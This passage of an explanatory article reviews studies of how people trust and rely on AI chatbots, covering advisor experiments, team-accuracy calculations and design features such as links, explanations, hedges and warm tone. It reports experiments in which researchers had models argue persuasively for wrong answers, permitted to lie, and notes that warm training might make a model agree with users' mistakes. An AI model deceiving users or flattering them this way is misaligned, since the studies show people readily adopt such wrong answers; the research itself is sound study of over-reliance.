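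A survey can also change the attitude it measures. Ryser and colleagues showed their participants an example of a hallucination, and some seem to have lost trust in ChatGPT when they saw it. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given her now made her feel insecure. Of the 187 users in that study, 31% reported a significant loss of trust because of hallucinations, but the questionnaire itself may have caused part of that loss.

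### Little trust and much reliance

Many people say they distrust AI and still use its output unchecked, partly because the survey questions about trust and use concern different things. Someone who expects AI to harm society may be thinking of lost jobs, and can consistently believe what a chatbot tells her about paracetamol. Gillespie and colleagues found that 65% of people considered AI systems technically able, for instance to give accurate output, while only 52% considered them safe and ethical. The difference between the questions explains much of the contrast in Pew's results, but less of the contrast in the Melbourne survey, where the researchers defined trust to include willingness to rely on a system's output.

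The people who distrust AI may also be different from those who rely on it. Gillespie and colleagues report that 52% of employees trust AI at work, which leaves 48% who are unwilling to trust it or neutral. If 66% have relied on unevaluated output, at least 14% of employees (66 + 48 − 100) must have done so without trusting AI, assuming that the figures describe the same people. But only 42% did so at least sometimes, and all of them could be among the 52% who trust AI. In the survey, trust and use of AI are moderately correlated (0.48).

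Low stakes explain some of the remaining unchecked use. In Ryser and colleagues' study, 11% of users said that they adjust their trust to the situation. The true share is probably higher, since people volunteered this in their own words. One user said she would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in fields she didn't know, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. But people don't limit unchecked use to harmless tasks. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, 31% of them sometimes or more often, although the question didn't cover how serious the mistakes were.

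Some evidence suggests that people may accept an answer they only half trust because checking it would take up the time they hoped to save. Pew Research Center found in April 2026 that users of chatbots for health information were more likely to call them convenient than accurate. In the Melbourne survey, 72% of employees admitted putting less effort into their work because they could rely on AI. Convenience does not seem to be the whole explanation, because some participants in a study by Yazan and colleagues never checked an answer, even with a search button beside the chatbot. Those who trusted chatbots more tended to check less, but the researchers measured trust after the questions, so using the chatbot could have influenced it.

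## Finding out whether reliance follows accuracy

To find out whether people rely on a chatbot more when it is more accurate, researchers have to control how often it is right. They can then test whether people follow a chatbot with a good record more than one with a bad record, and whether people follow a chatbot's right answers more than its wrong ones. If a student learns that a chatbot is bad at geography and ignores all its answers on the subject, she has adjusted to its record, but she will reject its right answers along with its wrong ones.

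### Advisors that are always right, or never

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied how people adjust to an advisor's record. They ran four preregistered experiments, meaning that they published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the pool. (It goes down, as only 19% of people in a trial run answered.)

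Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered them again, as in the judge-advisor design. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. Some groups saw the right answer after each conversation as feedback.

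The last three columns show how many people adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation, according to its record in the first four:

| Experiment | People | Feedback | Average confidence beforehand | Fifth piece of advice | Always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 21% | Right for about half | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 23% | Right for about half | 90% | 88% | 89% |
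| 3, conversations | 106 | Yes | 95% | Always wrong | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations | 97 | No | 95% | Always wrong | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI advisor | 140 | Yes | 90% | Right for about half | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human advisor | 123 | Yes | 90% | Right for about half | 51% | 45% | – |

(Experiment 3 had 420 participants in all. The others saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.)

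People followed an AI advisor with a good record much more than one with a bad record when they got feedback, but the record made no detectable difference when they didn't. In Experiment 2, nearly everyone followed the advisor whatever its record, so a good record could hardly have increased reliance. Reliance was lower in Experiment 3, where people followed the advisor that had always been wrong slightly more often than the one with a good record (48% against 38%). The margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 20 points, so a good record could still have a small benefit, but one close to the 46 points that Jones and colleagues found with feedback is very unlikely.

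People also trusted the advisor before it had built a good record. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, those who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 83% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and that people lose it when they see errors.

### Why a well-earned reputation can mislead

In the terms of the judge-advisor design, the 67% in Experiment 3 is an overreliance rate, because every one of those people gave up a right answer. For the fifth conversation, Jones and colleagues had picked the question on which each participant was most confidently right, and had the AI argue for the wrong answer. Among people whose advisor had always been right, the rate was 38% without feedback, so learning that the advisor was reliable made them more likely to be misled.

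The participants' trust in the advisor was still reasonable. Someone who starts by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely should give an advisor that has been right four times out of four a 5/6 chance (83%) of being right the next time. Across the experiments, answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were right only 55% of the time. A participant who knew both figures would have done well to follow the advisor, since she could not have known that the researchers had chosen a question she had answered correctly.

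### Human advisors, and ratings that don't match behaviour

The fourth experiment had 386 participants, 263 of whom received advice. Participants chose the advisor's answer 83% of the time with AI advisors and 65% with human advisors. These figures cover all five conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start, so they don't measure how often advisors changed people's minds. In first conversations where the advisor and participant disagreed, the figures were 83% for AI advisors and 50% for human advisors.

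Jones and colleagues told the human advisors, who were ordinary participants, to argue for a randomly chosen answer. These advisors often knew little about the subject, and their typical message was about a quarter as long as the AI's. The result is therefore not evidence that people would follow a chatbot over a doctor or a physics teacher.

The fifth conversations also show how well people separated right advice from wrong:

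| Advisor | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 78% | 63% | about 58% |
| Human | 65% | 33% | about 66% |

(The last column assumes that exactly half of the advice was right.)

People rejected 22% of the good advice from the AI and 35% of the good advice from human advisors (underreliance). They followed 63% of the bad advice from the AI and 33% of the bad advice from human advisors (overreliance). Their final accuracy was 8 points higher with human advisors because they rejected much more of the bad advice. That difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it may be due to chance.

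People's ratings of an advisor did not always match whether they followed its advice. Participants in Experiment 1 rated the advisor that had always been wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them had just followed its advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite mismatch when people discussed a donation with an AI or another person. Participants judged the AI more trustworthy and more convincing, but their donations were no different from those of people who had advice from a human or no advice. This doesn't count as underreliance, because a donation has no right answer.

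### How far these results apply

Jones and colleagues wrote questions that people would find hard. Participants got about half of them right, no better than guessing, so they had little knowledge to check the advice against. The percentages would probably be lower for easier questions, but people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university. The fourth experiment used a broader sample of adults and also found that people adjust when they get feedback, but everyone in it received feedback. So the finding that people don't adjust without feedback comes only from the students, who earned no money for right answers and had only five short conversations in one sitting.

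The biggest difference from ordinary use is that the researchers told the models to argue for an assigned answer and permitted them to lie. An ordinary chatbot makes most of its mistakes unintentionally and might withdraw one when a user objects. Its mistakes could also be harder to notice than those in the study, where some of the assigned answers were difficult to defend. The comparison between groups is more likely to hold for ordinary chatbots than any single percentage is, because all the AI advisors had the same kind of instructions.

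### People who choose to ask

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let participants decide when to consult a chatbot, as people do in everyday life. They used seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

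In the first of three studies, 121 people worked alone and 238 had GPT-4o beside each question, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation for each answer.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which people consulted it | 54.4% | 52.8% |
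| Advice followed, when they consulted it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| All answers that were right, consulted or not | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People who worked alone got 45.8% right. When people consulted the chatbot, they followed right advice only 13 points more often than wrong advice.

Participants followed wrong advice on 42% of all the questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong (0.528 × 0.798). The 79.8% figure is higher because it leaves out every question on which participants ignored the chatbot, so it does not mean that four in five people accept false answers from AI.

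The people who chose to consult the chatbot tended to trust AI more and to enjoy effortful thinking less, and those who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow wrong advice. If everyone had been required to read the chatbot's answer, the share following wrong advice might well have been lower than 79.8%.

Nobody recorded participants' initial answers either, so some who followed wrong advice might have written "10 cents" without it. The random assignment gives a better estimate of the chatbot's effect. Access raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 when the chatbot was wrong.

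A chatbot that was wrong about half the time raised people's overall accuracy from 46% to about 51%. Their average confidence rose more, from 65% to 77%, so they became more overconfident.

### A case of successful adjustment

In their third study, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 450 online participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every question whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those given payment and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right advice (92.2% against 87.6%). General suspicion of the chatbot would have made them reject more of the right advice too, so they must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

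The study doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that money is enough, since according to its title the effect occurs even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded. The paid group also did much better on a question without the chatbot, getting it right 64% of the time compared with 42%. They may have caught more of the chatbot's errors mainly because they were working harder.

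Even this group followed 58% of the wrong advice. Time pressure did not help either. In the second study, a 30-second limit reduced the share of right advice people followed from 80% to 67% but barely changed the share of wrong advice they followed (75% and 72%).

### How accurate the person and the model are together

The chatbot in these studies is wrong half the time, much more often than a good current model is on ordinary questions. We can use the rates from the first study to estimate how people would do with a more accurate model. Let *a* be that model's accuracy, and suppose people consult it on every question.

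When the model is right, people follow it 92.7% of the time and are right. If they reject its answer they must be wrong, because each question has only one right answer. When the model is wrong, people reject its answer 20.2% of the time, and some of those who do still get the question wrong. Over all three studies, people who received wrong advice rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but answered wrongly in 7.1%. About 73.5% of rejections (19.7/26.8) therefore led to a right answer. This gives

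team accuracy = 0.927 × a + 0.202 × 0.735 × (1 − a)

For a model that is right 60% of the time, the result is 0.556 + 0.059 = 61.6%. The last column repeats the calculation for the group with money and feedback, who followed 92.2% of right advice and corrected 37.1% of wrong advice:

| Model alone | Person and model | Person and model, with money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61.6% | 70.2% |
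| 70% | 69.3% | 75.7% |
| 80% | 77.1% | 81.2% |
| 90% | 84.9% | 86.7% |
| 95% | 88.8% | 89.4% |

The assumption about rejected advice matters mainly for weak models. If users found the right answer every time they rejected wrong advice, team accuracy would be 63.7% with the 60% model and 89.1% with the 95% model. If they never did, it would be 55.6% and 88.1%.

A more doubtful assumption is that people would follow advice at the same rates however accurate the model was. With feedback, they would probably follow a more accurate model more often. A better model's errors might also be harder or easier to spot than the ones in these studies.

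### When heavy reliance helps and when it harms

On these figures, people working alone are right 45.8% of the time, and people who consult the model do better than that once the model is right more than about 40% of the time. Relying heavily on a fairly accurate model is therefore sensible when the alternative is guessing.

When the model's accuracy is above about 67%, the person and the model together do worse than the model alone. With the 95% model, people lose 6.9 points by rejecting right answers and gain only 0.7 by correcting wrong ones. They would do better by copying every answer, so their main mistake is underreliance. With the 60% model, people lose 4.4 points by rejecting right answers, but 32% of all their answers are wrong ones they accepted from the model. Learning to catch errors helps far more with this model than with the 95% model, as the last column of the table shows.

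The stakes matter as well. Of 1,000 answers from the 95% model, 50 are wrong, and people would follow about 40 of those 50. That hardly matters in a pub quiz, but it would be alarming if the answers were drug doses.

Users can also check an answer before deciding whether to follow it. If an error would waste an hour and a five-minute check would always reveal it, checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is more than 5/60, or about 8%. A user should therefore check answers from the model that is 60% accurate but not from the one that is 95% accurate. If an error would waste 100 hours, the threshold falls to less than 0.1%, and the user should check both.

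### Medical decisions by members of the public

The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate for its users as it is in tests. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, give a reason to doubt this. They asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to identify the underlying condition in medical scenarios and choose what to do about it. They randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used other sources.

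Bean and colleagues note that models alone get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Yet they conclude from their experiment that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with a chatbot. According to the journal's press release on Nature Asia (2026), they read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes responded with misleading or incorrect information.

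An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, while a patient may not know which symptoms matter. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it has a full description and 40% of the time when an important symptom is missing, and that half of its users leave one out. Its accuracy in use is then 67.5%. By the formula above, users would be right about 67% of the time, not the 89% that the test score suggests, even though they followed its advice just as readily. (These numbers are invented.)

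Teaching people to trust the model either more or less would not fix this, because the problem begins before they see an answer. A model that prompted users for the missing symptom might help. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at this, but we can't tell from an exam score.

### What lets people adjust

Knowing something about the subject helps people resist wrong advice. Jones and colleagues pooled first conversations with the fifth conversations from Experiments 1, 2 and 4, in which the AI was as likely to be right after a bad record as after a good one. They estimate that people who were right gave up their answer 82% of the time if they were 50% confident and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. Among people who were wrong, the same rise in confidence made less difference (83% and 77%), perhaps because people who were right for good reasons could see what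 was wrong with the AI's argument. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as experts in a subject were not.

Rejecting a wrong answer did not make people more suspicious of the next one. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, participants without feedback accepted 81% of the AI's true answers and 48% of its false ones. In the fifth, they were still at least as likely to follow the AI that had always been wrong as the one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough of their own answer to keep it, but not to decide that the AI was unreliable.

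Some errors are easy to see. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half its day 10 size. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations. Across all questions, when the AI and the participant disagreed at the start, the AI won 71% of the time if it held its position and 8% if it gave way.

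But people can miss errors that are easy to check. It takes a few seconds to work out that a ball that costs 10 cents and a bat that costs $1 more add up to $1.20. Yet people who consulted the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first study accepted about four in five wrong answers to questions of this kind. Twice as many rejected such answers when they had money at stake and learned immediately whether they had been right.

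Feedback that quick and clear is rare outside an experiment. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code may see an error message within seconds, but someone who follows its tax advice may not learn of a mistake for a year, and someone who reads a wrong claim about a medieval battle may never find out. Users can get some feedback by asking the chatbot questions on the same subject and checking its answers against a reliable source. Their own memory is a less reliable check, since many of the participants' most confident answers were wrong.

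## Presenting answers so that trust follows accuracy

Few people get quick feedback on whether a chatbot was right, so designers try to help them judge its answers by adding explanations, links, confidence figures or warnings, or by changing the tone. Each of these can change how often people adopt the chatbot's answers, but it helps them tell right from wrong only if it affects adoption of right and wrong answers differently.

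### A test for any feature

To test a feature, researchers show people right and wrong answers with and without it. If *R* is the share of right answers that people adopt and *W* is the share of wrong ones, then

gain in discrimination = change in R − change in W

Suppose a warning lowers *R* from 90% to 70% and *W* from 60% to 40%. Fewer people are misled, but the gain is −20 − (−20) = 0, because the warning makes people reject all answers more often. If the warning lowered *W* to 40% and left *R* at 90%, the gain would be 20 points.

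Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment that supplies all the necessary numbers. They gave 308 people two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

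| Format | Right answers (R) | Wrong answers (W) | Change in R | Change in W | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | – | – | – |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | +11.0 | +4.6 | 6.4 |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +6.2 | −10.0 | 16.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +12.7 | −1.3 | 14.0 |

People agreed with the bare answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The margin of error on each gain is roughly 10 points, so the gain from explanations could be due to chance, but the gain from links is unlikely to be.

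### Explanations

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Explanations also raised people's confidence in their final answers, from 4.55 to 5.26 out of 7 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People followed the wrong answers with contradictory explanations less often than those with a consistent explanation or none. With only three such cases, the difference could partly come from the questions themselves. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether one would also make people reject a right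 answer. Even so, a developer who edits out contradictions without correcting the answer removes a clue that readers could have used to spot the error.

The type of explanation may also matter. In the experiment on entrance-exam problems by Palod and colleagues, other groups saw a *reasoning trace* (the text a model writes before it answers), a summary of the trace, or an argument in favour of the answer. The column for wrong answers below follows from the accuracy figures they published:

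| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 13.2 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 4.8 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 9.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 13.2 |

The two-sided explanation and the reasoning trace improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones equally, although Palod and colleagues credit only the two-sided explanation with a genuine improvement. The trace's gain came almost entirely from people accepting more right answers, while the two-sided explanation also led them to reject more wrong ones. The two-sided explanation is therefore the better choice where errors do serious harm. However, the groups were small and the margin of error on each gain is about 19 points, so none of these differences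 is well established.

Well-written explanations do not necessarily help readers judge a prediction. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written explanations of a program's predictions of household electricity use. An earlier study had rated such explanations highly for plausibility and coherence. In the first of five tasks, readers judged how far off each prediction was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the underlying data alone and 39.2% when they also had the explanation, a difference that chance could explain. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, and they made readers worse at noticing when unusual input data had made a prediction unreliable.

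That study used language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as readers, so its results are only weak evidence about how people would respond. Lukassen and colleagues report that explanatory text inflated confidence regardless of its content. In the first task, however, adding the account to the full data did not significantly change confidence.

### Links that few people open

Links did best in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, reducing agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points, although people opened one for only 22–28% of the answers that had them. That could still be enough to explain the drop. If the links affected only those who opened them, about 36% of those people would have had to change their answer. In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it.

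Users often check few of the references that chatbots give. In a test of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that people engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

People may prefer to check answers in their own way, so a low click rate on a chatbot's links doesn't prove that nobody checked. In the browser logs collected by Yazan and colleagues, links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited. This fits the results of *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users in which looking for more information online was the most common way to check an answer.

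The mere presence of links can raise trust. When Theta was wrong, adding links raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Their rating of how well Theta had justified its answer rose from 2.81 to 3.90. Both measures rose more when Theta was right, so the links helped people somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones, but they also made wrong answers look better supported. Some participants told Kim and colleagues that an answer with sources seemed more credible.

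All the links in that experiment led to real and relevant pages, which a chatbot can't guarantee. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found no evidence that participants noticed invalid references, although those who saw references spent more time on the first task and clicked more. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) is slightly more encouraging, because when people checked citations that the researchers had chosen at random, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. People who checked also trusted the answers less in general, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

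### Hedges in different languages

A hedge such as "I think it's Austin" can help readers only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had models answer multiple-choice questions in five languages and add a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. The researchers then showed bilingual speakers, 45 for each language, a hard geography question and only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer.

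| Language | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Strongly worded replies people relied on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

Multiplying the two rates estimates how often a strongly worded answer would be wrong and the reader would rely on it anyway. The estimate is rough because the rates come from different sets of questions, and these models date from 2024.

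Designers can't just translate a hedge, because people may respond to it differently in another language. The same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese, where hedging is a normal part of speech, than in English. This weakens the protection readers should have gotten from GPT-4o hedging far more in Japanese.

Participants never saw the answers, so they had only the wording to go on, and it was a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whatever their wording, so even a reader who followed their hedges perfectly would have gained almost nothing. The models expressed certainty or doubt because the researchers asked them to. They seldom do so in ordinary use, and people rely even more on plain statements than on emphatic ones.

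Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." changed both trust and reliance, though the effect depended heavily on the phrasing. A team that has tested one hedge can't assume another will work the same way.

### Why an accurate confidence figure may not help

A confidence percentage is less vague than "I think", but people can still interpret it differently. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took the percentage to be the probability that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't have to.

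The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 Americans. Each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with either a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source labels, sources with a verbal cue, or no indicator. Indicators had a small effect on how accurate people thought the answer was and how much they trusted the chatbot. The effect on trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right, which casts some doubt on a prediction from the interviews that people would be especially angry about a confident mistake. People were sceptical about the medical answers regardless of the indicator. All these measures were ratings, so they don't show whether the indicators would have helped anyone make a better decision.

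Even perfectly calibrated confidence figures can make a user's trust more accurate without improving her decisions. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 100 with 60%, and is right 90 times in the first group and 60 in the second. A user who had expected 90% accuracy throughout now expects 60% from the second group, so her trust is better calibrated. But if her own guesses would be right only half the time, she should still adopt all 200 answers, and she gets 150 right with or without the figures.

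The figures help only if she can do something about a doubtful answer, such as look it up. If she looks up the 100 answers in the 60% group, she finds 40 errors, whereas she finds 10 by looking up the same number in the other group. Without looking them up, she can't tell which 40 are wrong, because all 100 carry the same figure. Palod and colleagues cite earlier research on other AI systems in which showing confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because they could not tell right from wrong among answers with similar scores.

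### Warm chatbots and buttons for checking

A chatbot's tone indicates accuracy only if it varies with accuracy, so a uniformly friendly tone should not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues tested this by having a model rewrite neutral answers in a warm style without changing the facts. The warm versions had emojis, an opening of "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further.

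The results suggest that warmth made people agree with the chatbot more in general, with little or no effect on how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The paper emphasises the increased agreement with wrong answers because that effect was statistically significant (p = 0.030) and the effect on right answers narrowly was not (p = 0.057). But the two effects were almost the same size. For someone equally likely to agree or disagree with the neutral chatbot, the estimates imply that warmth would raise the chance of agreement to about 67% for a wrong answer and 66% for a right one.

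The experiment on false health information by Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, points the same way. McVerry reports that participants found the claims more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational, even when the claims were blatantly wrong. The researchers also compared four ways of encouraging people to check:

- no option to check
- an icon warning that the information might be wrong
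- an optional button for checking the evidence
- a button that people had to click before they could continue

The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it. They may already have been more doubtful, so the button may not explain the whole drop. Because all the chatbot's claims were false, nobody can calculate any improvement in how well people told true claims from false ones.

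Both experiments changed only the style of the answers. Training a model to be warm could also change what it asserts, for instance by making it more likely to agree with a user's mistake. To find out whether this lowers accuracy, a tester would have to score the model on the same questions before and after training, including questions where the user states a wrong answer.

### What better discrimination costs

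The format with the largest gain in discrimination is not always the best one to use. The figures from Kim and colleagues can be reweighted for models of different accuracy, assuming that people would behave the same way:

| Theta's accuracy | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.5% of final answers right | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| 90% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

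Links alone give the best result when Theta is right half the time. When it is right 90% of the time, including both links and explanations works best. Explanations alone then do better than links alone, because most of the answers they persuade people to accept are right.

Checking also takes time. When answers came without explanations, links added about 11 seconds per question when Theta was right and 30 when it was wrong, perhaps because people stopped to resolve the conflict. With the model that is right 90% of the time, that averages about 13 seconds per question for 6.6 more right answers per 100, or between three and four minutes for each additional right answer. That time is easier to justify for a medical question than for a quiz.

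Time spent searching may also be wasted. Yazan and colleagues found no detectable link between how many ordinary web pages participants opened and how accurate they were. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, so a search could easily turn up the same mistake. Participants who consulted other AI tools did better, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In a study cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject right answers. People in an experiment by Yazan and colleagues were also less likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot.

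The people who most need warnings may ignore them, since those who trust chatbots more tend to check less. An optional button for checking an answer will mostly serve people who would have checked anyway. Making this check compulsory reaches everybody but takes up their time on every answer, including the right ones.

### Choosing between two formats

Suppose a team wants to know whether to show answers with an explanation only (format A) or with an explanation and short quotations from the sources (format B). The users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed liked quotations because they made checking easier, but a preference doesn't show that B would improve decisions. A small experiment could find out:

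1. *Collect real answers.* Take questions that users have asked, have people mark the chatbot's answers, and select equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The wrong ones should be the chatbot's own mistakes, since errors written for the experiment may be easier to spot.
2. *Change only the format.* Prepare every answer in both formats and assign people to A or B at random. Each person sees four right answers and four wrong ones.
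3. *Record decisions.* Ask for the person's own answer first, then the final answer, and log the time and any sources opened. Ratings of trust are optional.
4. *Calculate R and W for each format*, and from them the gain.
5. *Weight the results* by the chatbot's accuracy in ordinary use and by the cost of each kind of mistake.

For the fourth step to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 10 points, the team would need about 500 right and 500 wrong answers in each format. That is about 2,000 answers in total, or 250 people judging eight each, if the answers are roughly independent.

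Suppose people adopt 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones with format A, and 88% and 58% with format B. The gap between the two rates is 20 points with A and 30 with B, a gain of 10 points for B. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers, B would lead people to reject 19 more right answers (2% of 950) and adopt 6 fewer wrong ones (12% of 50). If each answer also takes 10 seconds longer to read in format B, users would spend almost three more hours on the 1,000 answers. Even ignoring that time, B is better only if adopting a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one. A is therefore probably the better choice for film recommendations, and B for drug doses.
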